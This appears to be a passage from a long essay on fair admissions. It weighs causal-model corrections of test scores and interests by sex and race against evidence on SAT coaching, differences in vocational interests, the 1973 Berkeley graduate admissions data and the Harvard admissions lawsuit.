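A gap in mathematics is real, like diabetes, and an engineering student would struggle with it in any society. But support can fix it, as with lack of transport, whereas no support makes the drug work better for a diabetic. A university can teach the missing mathematics, so an offer that includes a summer course may be better than either a rejection or extra points, at least for applicants who could catch up in a summer.

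The postcode fails the test because it would probably lose most of its predictive value in a society without residential segregation, as Loi and colleagues argue when they discuss using it to predict loan repayment. This is a reason not to mark applicants down for where they live. The university can still use postcodes to decide where to offer free tutoring, because Loi and colleagues treat a failed test as an extra reason in favour of supportive uses. Adding points for a postcode is harder to classify, since it supports one applicant and takes a place from another.

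Whether declared interest passes depends on why it predicts success. If it does so because keen students work harder, it passes, even if discouragement has made fewer women keen. But suppose women leave engineering more often than equally keen men because other students harass them. A program trained on student records that reflect this might give women lower scores, and its evidence would fail.

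The score and the declared interest therefore both pass, so the test gives no reason to correct one and not the other. Passing depends on how an attribute relates to later success, whereas selective correction depends on how sex came to affect the attribute. For the same reason, the test does not identify the effect of coaching. If everyone had equal coaching, a mathematics score would predict success at least as well as it does now, so the score passes even though it overstates the skill of coached applicants.

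### What the places are for

Elizabeth Anderson, a political philosopher, defends affirmative action in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) as a way to dismantle the continuing causes of racial injustice, which she contrasts with compensation for past wrongs. According to Eidelson, Anderson points out that cash payments to every member of a disadvantaged group, or help concentrated on its poorest members, would compensate people better. Extra points in admissions help only those already close to getting a place, who are rarely the worst off.

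Eidelson makes a similar case about "patterned inequality", which is inequality that follows lines such as race or sex. One of its harms is that stereotypes can become self-fulfilling. If employers expect few women to have engineering skills, girls have less reason to acquire them, and the expectation stays true. Eidelson argues that this would be just as harmful if the pattern had arisen innocently. A university that accepts the argument doesn't need to know how much of a score gap comes from coaching, schooling or anything else in the past.

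It does need to know what its policy will achieve. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants can get mortgages. If many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the policy could make the pattern worse. Similarly, admitting more women to engineering could reinforce the stereotype if many of them failed because the department gave them no help with the mathematics.

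Aiming for integration leads to different adjustments than correcting scores does. A correction for preparation gives a woman four points whether she applies for engineering or literature. If women already fill most of the places in literature, the goal of integration gives no reason to help her there, but it might justify more than four points in engineering.

The argument also gives a university a reason to try to interest girls in engineering, because their lack of interest helps to keep the pattern going. Visits to schools and a preference for women who apply for engineering would do more here than extra points for literature applicants.

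Another argument from purpose holds that an attribute may count in admissions if it is relevant to study. Anderson defines merit as any characteristic through which people advance an institution's proper mission when performing their role in it. T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher whom Eidelson cites, requires selection on grounds rationally related to the reason for having the positions, which rules out nepotism.

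By this standard, a university can count mathematics scores for engineering even though men have had better mathematics teaching. For literature, it should drop the mathematics score instead of correcting it, unless the course includes mathematics. An applicant's interest in the subject is also relevant if it helps predict whether she will finish the course. The standard of relevance therefore applies to both scores and interests, and supports correcting either only where it is inaccurate.

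But this conclusion depends on how the university describes its mission. If the mission is to produce the best engineers, an applicant's sex seems irrelevant. If it includes making engineering a profession that serves and represents everyone, being a woman may help an applicant advance the mission, and so could count as merit under Anderson's definition. The university would then have a reason to allow a direct effect of sex. But a university can also write its mission to suit the students it already wants, so an appeal to the mission is weak unless the mission itself can be justified.

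### Can the same person have another sex or race?

Corrections based on a causal model compare a woman with the man she would have been. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this comparison rests on a mistake about what sex is. A causal graph shows sex as a trait that exists on its own and then affects others, such as career goals and choice of department. They think many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

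They illustrate this with a researcher who might try to separate the effect of being Catholic from the effects of attending Mass and believing in the resurrection. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would no longer mean what it means now. Mass partly constitutes Catholicism, as hydrogen partly constitutes water, rather than being an effect of it.

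Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex violates this assumption. In the Berkeley admissions example, part of what it means to be a woman is that fewer women apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men. If that changed, there would be no reason to expect the other effects of sex to stay the same.

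This is a serious problem for selective correction, which gives a woman a man's preparation but keeps the interests that women have now. Adding an arrow to the graph was enough to handle the earlier difficulty, that preparation can change interests. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that in a society where girls and boys had the same mathematical preparation, the variable labelled "sex" would itself stand for something different.

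Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that discrimination is a distinctive wrong only because of these social meanings. A committee that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but earlobes do not affect what others expect of a person or which careers seem suitable. If they did, rejecting people for their earlobes would be more like sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little moral basis for separating the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects.

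Hu has also described a practical version of the problem, which Jessica Hullman (2023) quotes in the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML...*, on the difficulty of using causal methods in machine learning. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could be any of three students:

- a student at the same school with 3.7
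- a student at the same school with 3.9, after an adjustment for the gap between Black and white students there
- a student at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82, after an adjustment for the national gap

Each of these comparisons makes sense once someone has specified it. But "Jamal, if he were white" could refer to any of them, so a university that corrected his grades would have to choose one.

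### Replies to the objection

One reply is to change only the race or sex that a decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the name on a job application. Kusner and colleagues regard this as changing one aspect of race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, answer that the same problem arises again, because perceptions of race are closely connected to perceptions of names and schools. Even if the reply succeeds, it helps only with the direct path. Changing the name on an application shows how a committee reacts to a woman, but not what she would have scored with better teaching.

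Other researchers treat names and similar attributes as proxies for race that an experimenter can change separately. Mossé and colleagues object that Naftali Weinberger's version, which calls these attributes signals, works only if schooling, income and social position are also signals and not parts of race. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. For someone who accepts this narrower view, the ordinary causal graph still works, and a university can sort the graph's paths as before.

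Maya Sen and Omar Wasow compare race to a bundle of sticks, whose parts can be changed separately. For sex, one part might be the quality of a girl's mathematics teaching, and another might be encouragement to become an engineer. A university could then ask what a female applicant would have scored with the teaching that boys received, without imagining her as a boy. This suits selective correction because the university can decide separately whether to correct for teaching and for encouragement. Kohler-Hausmann has worried that changing one part can alter how the others fit together. Such an effect seems unlikely when a university adjusts one applicant's score, but more likely if a country changes how it teaches all its girls.

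In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) think critics overlook an advantage of causal models. Older tests for discrimination compare people of different sexes whose other attributes are similar. A causal model changes a person's sex and also the attributes that sex affects. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. The model gives her male counterpart a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and the test compares how the bank treats women like her and men like him.

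This answers the objection that causal methods change sex and hold everything else fixed, but it does not show that sex is separate from the attributes it is supposed to affect. It is also a better defense of full correction than of selective correction, which deliberately holds some of those attributes fixed. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe the causal model as an agreed view of the problem, not as established truth, so people who disagree about the role of sex could build different models.

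*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which do not require modularity. They keep the model's causal laws fixed and trace a different case back to the background conditions that would have led to it, rather than changing a person's race directly. Those conditions may change several attributes at once, so this approach offers no obvious way to change an applicant's score while keeping her interests the same.

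Mossé and colleagues accept that society partly constitutes race and sex, and propose to model them at two levels. They compare this to a bird that pecks at anything red. Being crimson is a way of being red, so it does not cause an object to be red. One model can therefore describe how the bird reacts to red and blue, and another how it reacts to crimson and cyan, with a rule connecting the two. Similarly, an upper-level model can contain race, and a lower-level one the appearance, ancestry and social conditions that make it up. Each model needs to be modular only within itself.

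The two levels are consistent only if different ways of making the same upper-level change have roughly the same effect. This may not hold in admissions. In the example with 80 and 84 points, giving a woman men's coaching adds one point, and giving her men's teaching adds three. Calling both "the effect of sex" hides a difference that matters to the university. The university would do better to use the lower model, where it can still sort effects path by path, including any effect of teaching on interests.

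Mossé and colleagues emphasise that choosing which attributes to change is partly a moral decision. They imagine a test for discrimination in which a man and a woman both wear skirts and make-up to job interviews. Norms about clothing are part of what gender is, but a researcher may still have good reason to compare a man and a woman who dress the same way. Similarly, a university can accept that interests are part of what sex means socially and still compare women with men who have the same interests. The university must give moral reasons for this comparison, because the model does not provide them.

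The last reply is to imagine the injustice removed but the person's race or sex unchanged. Loi and colleagues say their test avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection because it does this. Hellman likewise attributes women's lower incomes to injustice rather than to being female. A critic could answer that nobody can imagine a society without its segregation unless they change everything else about it too. Loi and colleagues think this goes too far, because many mechanisms do not depend on injustice. They ask only for reasonable confidence about the imagined world.

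It is easy to be reasonably confident about whether engineers would still need mathematics in a just society, but much harder to be confident about how many women would want to be engineers. Loi and colleagues imagine a just society only to judge whether evidence would still be informative. A university that used the idea to calculate scores would need to know more about that society.

This approach would also have the university choose which injustices to correct for, rather than which causal paths. In the earlier case where preparation affects interest, correcting for unequal teaching would raise a woman's score and also credit her with the interest that better teaching would have given her. Other injustices might have reduced her interest as well, but the university may have little idea by how much. It could leave the rest of the difference in interest uncorrected because it cannot estimate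 the correction, without claiming that she is responsible for that difference.

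## Measurements of preparation and interests

The running example assumes that women score lower because they get less preparation, and that women and men differ in interests for other reasons. Wang, Sridhar and Blei built the first assumption into their simulation without measuring it. Most research on preparation compares students by family income or race, and the little that compares them by sex does not show that American women get less coaching. Research on interests finds large differences between the sexes but establishes much less about their causes.

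### How much coaching adds, and who gets it

Most studies of coaching concern the SAT, an American entrance exam with mathematics and verbal sections, each scored from 200 to 800. In *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching to Estimate the Effect*, Domingue and Briggs (2009) used a national survey that began in 2002 with students in their second year of high school. They counted students as coached if they had taken a commercial course.

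Domingue and Briggs's main sample was 1,552 students who had also taken the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT. Coached students scored 31 points higher than uncoached students in mathematics and 23 higher in the verbal section. But they had already done better on the PSAT, came from richer families and did more homework. After adjusting for these and other differences, Domingue and Briggs attributed only 11 of the 31 points and 6 of the 23 to coaching.

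They also tried matching, which uses each student's record to estimate how likely she was to get coaching, then compares coached and uncoached students who were about equally likely to get it. The better-balanced comparisons produced estimated gains of 12 to 15 points in mathematics and 6 to 9 in the verbal section, though the verbal gain could be due to chance. Neither method can adjust for things the survey didn't measure, such as how badly a student wanted to get into a particular college.

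Older and broader estimates are similar. *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, a 1980 review, reports average gains over control groups of about 13 points in mathematics and 9 in the verbal section. It also describes a government study in which one commercial school had a negligible effect and another raised scores by 20 to 30 points in each section. A 2009 report by Derek Briggs for an association of admissions counsellors put the usual gain at about 30 points, according to beSpacific's *Report Highlights Test Prep Paradox*. All these figures predate the 2016 redesign of the SAT.

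Gains of this size can still determine who gets in. Education Week (2009) reported that a substantial minority of colleges in the association's survey used cut-offs or gave weight to small differences in scores.

Whether men get more coaching matters for a correction by sex. The shares that Domingue and Briggs report imply that about 22% of the women and 24% of the men in their main sample had taken a course. Among students who took the SAT without the PSAT, about 21% of the women and 17% of the men had. Coaching seemed to work equally well for both sexes. If it adds 15 points and the share of men coached is 2 percentage points higher, it raises men's average by about a third of a point relative to women's. Yet women with the same coaching, practice scores, school grades and number of mathematics credits scored 13 points lower than men in mathematics.

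So a university that corrected these women's scores for unequal coaching would hardly have changed them. Something else must explain the 13 points. It might be worse teaching, because the survey counted mathematics credits but did not record what happened in the lessons. More recently, women in the class of 2025 averaged 522 in reading and writing, two points more than men, according to WIA Report's *Men Still Hold an Edge on Women on the SAT* (2025), so men's overall lead must come from mathematics.

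The case for correcting by income is better. Coaching added 15 points in mathematics for students from the richest quarter of families and 5 for everyone else, perhaps because richer families buy better courses. Correcting by race is less straightforward. In the main sample, about 31% of Black students had taken a course, compared with 22% of other students, so a correction by race for access to coaching alone would have taken points away from Black students.

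Even a reliable estimate of the average effect of coaching would be a poor guide to its effect on one applicant. When Domingue and Briggs sorted students by how likely they were to get coaching, the estimated effect on mathematics scores ranged from minus 18 points in the least likely group to plus 72 in the most likely. Some of this range is probably noise, and students within a group still differed in other ways. But a university that added 12 points for every applicant without coaching could give some applicants far too many points and others far too few.

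### Access to advanced courses

Schools differ more clearly in the courses they offer. In the US Department of Education's civil rights survey for 2020–21, about 35% of high schools with high Black and Latino enrolment offered calculus, compared with 54% of schools where that enrolment was low. A university can account for this by considering which school an applicant attended, without using her race.

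This doesn't help much with differences by sex, since most American girls and boys attend the same schools. If fewer girls take an advanced course that their school offers, course records alone cannot show whether a teacher discouraged them or they preferred another subject.

Courses and coaching also interact. Domingue and Briggs found that coaching added about 12 points more per section for students who had taken an Advanced Placement course, a college-level course taught in high school. An admissions method that corrects for each separately may therefore give an applicant who had neither less than she lost.

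### Do scores understate what students can do?

We can check the accuracy argument for correcting scores against college grades. If coaching inflates rich students' scores, poorer students should do better at college than rich students with the same scores.

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, looked for this pattern in the records of 14,620 students at several of the most selective American colleges. They compared first-year grades, on a four-point scale, after adjusting for school grades and other characteristics. At an SAT score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools earned grades 0.03 points lower than other students, a difference that could be due to chance. The deficit was 0.04 for students from the poorest families, 0.07 for those whose parents had not been to college, and 0.11 for those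 from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. The last deficit is close to the difference in grades predicted by a 100-point difference in SAT scores, which is about 0.10 points.

At these colleges, then, adding points for income or race would not make the predictions more accurate. A larger study, *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), used records of 223,858 students at 171 institutions. It found the same direction of error for race and parents' education, but the opposite for women. The researchers work for the College Board, which owns the exam. The table shows how far each group's first-year grades were above or below the prediction.

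| Group | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from SAT and school grades |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Black students | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic students | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| White students | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Parents' highest qualification: high school diploma | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Parents' highest qualification: graduate degree | +0.03 | +0.04 |

Marini and colleagues call these errors minor, but women's grades were 0.28 points higher than men's relative to what their SAT scores predicted. This difference seems to support correcting women's scores.

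The likely reason is conscientiousness, with preparation playing little part. Keiser, Sackett and colleagues (2016), in *Why Women Perform Better in College Than Admission Scores Would Predict*, examined a large university course and scores on the ACT, a rival exam. The ACT underpredicted the points women earned for discussion and extra credit, which depend more on conscientiousness, but not their marks on exams and quizzes. A university that wanted to predict grades could add points for being a woman, but careless women would then get credit for diligence and diligent men would not. It would do better to measure diligence, which school grades already do in part.

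Keiser and colleagues also found that differences in the courses women and men take explain a small part of the gap. This complicates the check, because students' interests affect the grades meant to show their preparation.

The check also doesn't prove that preparation is equal. The effect of luck on high scores can hide the effect of unequal coaching, as it almost did for the woman and man who both scored 85 in the earlier example. Predictions for poorer students can therefore be accurate even if paid coaching raised richer students' scores.

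These studies also include only students who were admitted. If a college already makes allowances for disadvantage, it may accept a poorer applicant with a score of 1400 whose essays and references are weaker than those of a richer applicant with the same score. The poorer student's grades could then match the prediction from her score even if the score understated her mathematics. Such allowances seem to be common. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, conclude that elite colleges consider an applicant's background when they interpret scores. High-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted if they reported their scores.

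First-year grades might also be too early a test if badly taught students need time to catch up. *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2024) followed students for four years. Among those with an A average from high school, students with SAT scores of 1400 or more had first-year grades 0.35 points higher than students with scores from 1000 to 1190. By the fourth year, the difference in cumulative grades was 0.22 points. The gap may have narrowed partly because the lower scorers caught up, but a quarter of the original sample had gone by then, and those who left may have been the ones who were struggling.

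How much the correction matters depends on how much a university needs the score. At the selective colleges, Friedman and colleagues found that test scores predicted first-year grades about four times as strongly as high school grades did. But at a large urban public system, Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, found that high school grades were four to six times as predictive of graduation within six years as test scores were. A university like that could give the SAT little weight, and how to correct it would then matter less.

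A college can remove some advantages of wealth without correcting scores. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) found that applicants from the richest 1% of families were 58% more likely to get into the most selective private colleges than middle-class applicants with the same scores. The colleges gave preference to the children of alumni, recruited athletes and applicants with stronger non-academic credentials. Test scores predicted greater success after college, but these three factors did not. A college could stop favouring the children of alumni without estimating what any applicant would have scored in another family.

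### How much interests differ

Psychologists measure interests with questionnaires, called inventories, that ask how much someone would enjoy various activities or jobs. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined data from 47 inventories, with 503,188 respondents. It reports sex differences as d, the difference between men's and women's average scores divided by the standard deviation.

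To show what d could mean for admissions, the last column of the table gives the share of the most interested tenth of applicants who would be women if equal numbers of women and men applied and interest followed a bell curve with the same spread in each sex.

| Interest | d (positive if men are more interested) | Women among the most interested tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.11 | 11% |
| Science | 0.36 | 35% |
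| Mathematics | 0.34 | 35% |
| Artistic work | −0.35 | 65% |
| Social work and helping people | −0.68 | 77% |

The gap in engineering interest is about three times the gap in mathematics interest, so a dislike of mathematics doesn't fully explain it. It is also far larger than the 13-point difference in SAT mathematics, which is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. A university that corrected for scores but not interests would probably leave most of the imbalance in engineering.

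But the size of the gap depends partly on the questionnaire. The average difference between the sexes ranged from 0.08 to 0.79 across inventories, and Su and colleagues found that some ways of choosing the questions can greatly reduce it. A questionnaire that measures interest in machines by asking about car repair may give a different result from one that asks about sewing machines. *Interests, Gender, and Science*, a commentary on this kind of research, argues that some of the scales combine items too different to share a label, and that "things versus people" is a misleading description.

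In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether to remove sex differences from interest inventories, a dispute that closely resembles the one over selective correction. Dale Prediger and Nancy Cole wanted to remove them because they thought the purpose of an inventory was to help people explore careers. Gary Gottfredson and John Holland replied that women's and men's interests reflected their different upbringings, and that a measure which hid the difference would be worse at predicting what people went on to do. Studies of accuracy didn't settle the matter. Scores that kept the sex differences did better when researchers counted correct predictions overall, while scores that removed them did better when researchers gave each type of career equal weight.

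Interests and choices can also change at different rates. Su and colleagues write that sex differences in interests have not shrunk much since the 1930s. But over the four decades before their study, women went from a minority to a majority of master's students in biology, psychology and the social sciences. Many women must have chosen these subjects for reasons that an interest inventory would not have measured, such as whether departments would admit them or employers would hire them. So an applicant's intended subject is an imperfect measure of her interests, and a university that wants to respect interests has to decide whether it means the applicant's interests or her choice of subject.

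Sex differences in interests also change with age. Kevin Hoff and colleagues combined 49 studies that followed more than 20,000 people between the ages of 11 and 42. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Gender differences in vocational interests decrease with age, study finds* reports that the differences grow sharply during puberty and then tend to shrink. Universities therefore ask people what they want to study at an age when men's and women's interests may differ more than they will later.

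If discouragement caused most of the difference in interests between women and men, one might expect that difference to be smaller in countries with more gender equality. *Gender Differences in Vocational Interests Across 57 Countries* (2024) tested this with data from 109,460 people. In more equal countries, the sexes differed more in practical, scientific and social interests, and less in artistic, business and clerical ones. National wealth did not explain most of these patterns.

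The result for practical and scientific interests is evidence against a simple account in which equality makes the gap disappear, but it doesn't show that the gap is innate. The equality index covers things such as pay, schooling and seats in parliament, and a country can do well on all of them while its physics teachers still expect less of girls. Countries also differ in many ways besides equality.

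A stable difference also wouldn't show that people had chosen freely. Parents could have been giving construction sets mainly to boys since the 1930s, and the resulting difference would look just as stable as one caused by a natural preference.

### When a classroom visit changes a choice

Experiments can show whether a particular influence changes what students choose. Thomas Breda, Julien Grenet, Marion Monnet and Clémentine Van Effenterre ran a large one in high schools in the Paris region in 2015–16. Fifty-six women with a background in science made one-hour classroom visits to talk about their careers and about women in science. About 20,000 students took part, and the classes that got a visit were chosen at random.

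The visits raised the share of final-year girls who went on to selective science programmes from 11% to 14.5%. Most of the increase came from girls who were already good at mathematics. The visits had no detectable effect on the subject choices of students two years younger, although they weakened stereotypes about scientific jobs in both age groups. The most effective visitors improved students' view of scientific careers without dwelling on how few women work in science.

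Catherine Porter and Danila Serra found a larger effect at an American university, where women who had studied economics returned to speak to introductory classes. The visits raised the share of women who chose to major in economics by 8 percentage points, from a base of 9%.

An hour's visit is very unlikely to have improved these students' mathematics, so their choices must have depended on something other than preparation. Some of them probably had a mistaken idea of what the work is like or who does it. That is a reason to give students better information, but it doesn't show that their earlier preferences were unjust. A likeable dentist could presumably persuade a few students to choose dentistry over law, but that wouldn't mean society had wronged them by letting them prefer law.

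The French result also gives a much smaller correction for interests than the three points the literature applicant received under full correction in the first example. Suppose a university instead used the effect of a classroom visit, and that no visit put anyone off science. Of every 100 girls, 89 would not have entered a selective science programme without a visit, and 3.5 of those 89 would have entered with one. Each of the 89 therefore has about a 4% chance of being a girl who would have entered with a visit. With six points for an engineering application, her correction is about a quarter of a point.

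The quarter-point correction makes up for the lack of one hour with a scientist, while the three-point correction makes up for every effect that being female had on the applicant's choice of subject. No experiment has measured that total effect, because it would have to change how families, schools and friends treat a girl from birth.

Even the quarter of a point is an average over girls who would have changed their minds and girls who would not. The experiment cannot identify which girls were which, because no girl both had a visit and went without one. The average may also include some girls whom the visits put off. If visits attracted 5 girls in every 100 and put off 1.5, the net increase would be the same. A university could still act on the result by arranging visits to schools, but it could not use the result to work out what a particular applicant would have wanted.

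## Admissions records at Berkeley and Harvard

Analysts look for discrimination in admissions records by comparing applicants who differ in sex or race but share other recorded attributes, such as grades or intended subject. Holding an attribute fixed like this amounts to calling it admissible, because the comparison then excludes any effect of sex or race that runs through it. Whether the records from Berkeley in the 1970s and Harvard in the 2010s seemed to show discrimination depended on which attributes the analyst held fixed.

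### The reversal at Berkeley

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. With so many applicants, a gap of nine percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Each department chose its own students, so Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, in a 1975 article in *Science*, compared women and men who had applied to the same department. Few departments had a gap in admission rates too large to be due to chance, and about as many of these seemed to favour women as men. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

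| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments, yet men were 15 points ahead overall. The reason is where people applied. About half of the men chose A or B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants of either sex, but only 7% of the women did. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

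Freedman and colleagues remove the effect of department by calculating the admission rates men and women would have had if each group had applied to the departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined. The resulting rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, so the men's lead becomes a small lead for women.

The women's lead comes entirely from department A, to which only 108 women applied. The same calculation for the other five departments gives about 33% for both sexes. The result also depends on whose applications serve as the standard. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, about 556 women would have got in, compared with the roughly 557 who did. So if women and men in each department were equally qualified, sex made almost no difference to these women as a group. But if women had spread their applications across departments as the men did, and kept their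 own success rate in each, just over half of them would have got in, compared with 45% of the men.

### Whether the choice of department should count

Papers on causal fairness often use Berkeley as an example of an effect that a fair decision may keep. Kilbertus and colleagues treat department choice as a resolving variable, and Kusner and colleagues accept the resulting gap if applicants controlled that choice. The committees also had no say in who applied to them.

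The effect of removing the gap is another reason to accept it. With the same total number of places, equalizing men's and women's overall admission rates across the six departments would mean admitting about 155 more women and 155 fewer men. Departments A and B together had rejected only about 27 women, so at least 128 of the extra women would need places in C, D, E and F, where women were already admitted at about the same rate as men. A man applying to one of those four departments would face a higher bar because other men had applied to A and B.

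Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell thought the committees were fair on the whole, but they did not think women had been treated fairly before they applied. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded, where fewer students finished their degrees and job prospects were often worse. They also noted that the departments that were easier to get into tended to require more undergraduate mathematics.

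Department choice is hard to classify because it can reflect mathematical preparation as well as interest. A woman who had taken little mathematics might have been unable to apply to a department that was easier to get into, even if the subject interested her. A university that wanted to correct for preparation but not for interest would have to separate their effects, and the table above doesn't include the data needed to do that.

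Departments may also have discouraged women. A few years before the 1973 admissions, the UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* drew attention to how women were treated differently in academic life. Only 15 women were full professors at Berkeley at the time. The report included a survey of women graduate students about the difficulties they had faced.

A comparison within departments leaves out women who decided not to apply, so an unwelcoming department can appear to favor women. Department A admitted about 89 of its 108 female applicants. If another 35 women had applied and been rejected, its admission rate for women would have been 62%, the same as for men. A reputation that kept away a few dozen weaker applicants would therefore be enough to produce the women's 20-point lead. There is no evidence that this happened in department A, but the admission rates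 cannot rule it out.

Berkeley also decided how many places each department had. If it had given more money and places to the fields that women chose, more women would have got in without any committee changing its standards. Comparing men and women within each department takes the number of places as given, which is reasonable for judging a committee but less so for judging the whole university.

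### Two models of admission to Harvard

In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, claiming among other things that it held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. Two economists analysed Harvard's records. Peter Arcidiacono, working for the plaintiff, found a penalty against Asian Americans, and David Card, working for Harvard, did not.

*Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) presents a version of the plaintiff's analysis. It covers American applicants to six successive classes and leaves out recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants with connections to donors. Harvard admitted 5.13% of the remaining Asian American applicants and 4.89% of the white ones.

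But the Asian American applicants had much stronger academic records. Although there were 42% more white than Asian American applicants overall, there were 46% more Asian Americans than whites in the top tenth by grades and test scores. Harvard admitted 15.3% of the white applicants in that tenth and 12.7% of the Asian Americans.

The table shows how the estimated effect of being Asian American changes with the attributes that the model holds fixed.

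| Attributes held fixed | Effect on the chance of admission (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | +0.24 |
| Academic record, background, school, intended major and most of Harvard's ratings | −1.02 |
| The same, plus parents' occupations and intended career | −0.75 |
| The same as in the second row, plus the personal rating | −0.54 |
| Card's preferred model, which has all of these and includes athletes and alumni children | No significant effect |

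One percentage point is about a fifth of Asian American applicants' chance of getting in. Across the roughly 40,000 in the sample, it comes to about 400 places over six years. Adding the personal rating to the model cuts the estimate almost in half.

Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, objects that a model should include everything Harvard considered, and accuses Arcidiacono of modelling what he thinks Harvard should value. Good grades do little to distinguish Harvard applicants, because more than 8,000 applicants to one class had a perfect grade average and Harvard admitted 1,756 American students that year. Card also found a slightly positive effect, which could be due to chance, for Asian American women and for Asian Americans from California, who together make up nearly two-thirds of Asian American applicants.

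Card's result depends on including the personal rating. Arcidiacono and colleagues report that a significant penalty appears when they drop only this rating and keep all of Card's other choices. Harvard's own research office had also found a significant penalty in all of the several models it estimated before the trial.

### The personal rating

Harvard's admissions staff give each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, with 1 as the best score. The rating is closely related to admission. In Arcidiacono and colleagues' sample, 84% of admitted white applicants had a 1 or a 2, compared with 18% of those not admitted.

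About 21% of white applicants and 18% of Asian Americans received a 1 or a 2 on Harvard's personal rating. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, the shares were 30% for white applicants, 22% for Asian Americans and 47% for Black applicants. Arcidiacono and colleagues conclude that race affects the rating directly, so they leave it out of their preferred model. If staff mark Asian Americans down for their race, comparing applicants with the same rating hides part of the discrimination.

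Card answers that the staff saw more than the records contain, including essays and full letters of recommendation. An applicant's essay could easily affect how courageous or kind she seems. Card also accuses Arcidiacono of inconsistency. Asian Americans receive higher academic and extracurricular ratings, and lower personal ratings, than their recorded attributes predict. Arcidiacono attributes the higher ratings to strengths missing from the records but the lower ones to bias.

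Arcidiacono and colleagues treat the personal rating differently from the academic and extracurricular ratings because of how the unexplained racial differences change as they add attributes to their models. The differences in the academic and extracurricular ratings generally shrink, which suggests that a complete set of attributes would explain them, but the differences in the personal rating grow. Asian Americans are also stronger than white applicants on the recorded attributes that correlate with a good personal rating, so one might expect them to be at least as strong on the unrecorded ones.

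This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it assumes that essays and letters follow the same pattern as the rest of the file. Harvard's ratings of the letters are mixed evidence for that. About 25% of both white and Asian American applicants received a 1 or a 2 for their counsellors' letters, but in the top academic tenth the shares were 45% for white applicants and 38% for Asian Americans. Harvard graduates who interviewed applicants gave high personal ratings to half of each group. Unlike most of the admissions staff, these interviewers had met the applicants, but they had not read the same material as the staff.

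Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2023. Burroughs accepted that Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than otherwise similar white applicants, but did not find that Harvard had intentionally discriminated against them. She thought the difference might have come partly from what teachers and counsellors wrote.

That explanation matters for whether Harvard intended to discriminate, but it does not justify using the rating. If teachers describe equally kind students differently because of their race, a university that relies on the letters passes on the teachers' bias. The accuracy argument for correcting test scores then also applies to the rating.

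Card tried something close to a selective correction. He replaced each applicant's personal, academic and extracurricular ratings with the ones Arcidiacono's models predicted as most likely once the effect of race was removed. He again found no consistent or significant evidence of bias. But this replacement also removes most of what is individual to the applicant, so someone with an unusually moving essay gets the rating typical for her grades, school and background.

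The correction that Wang, Sridhar and Blei use for test scores would instead change each rating by the estimated effect of race and leave the rest of the rating as it was. This is harder when ratings come in whole steps. Arcidiacono estimates that treating Asian American applicants like white applicants would raise the share of them with a 1 or a 2 by about four percentage points. Most would therefore keep their rating and about four in every hundred would move up to a 2 or better, but the model could not be used to identify which applicants should move up.

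### Alumni children, parents' jobs and intended majors

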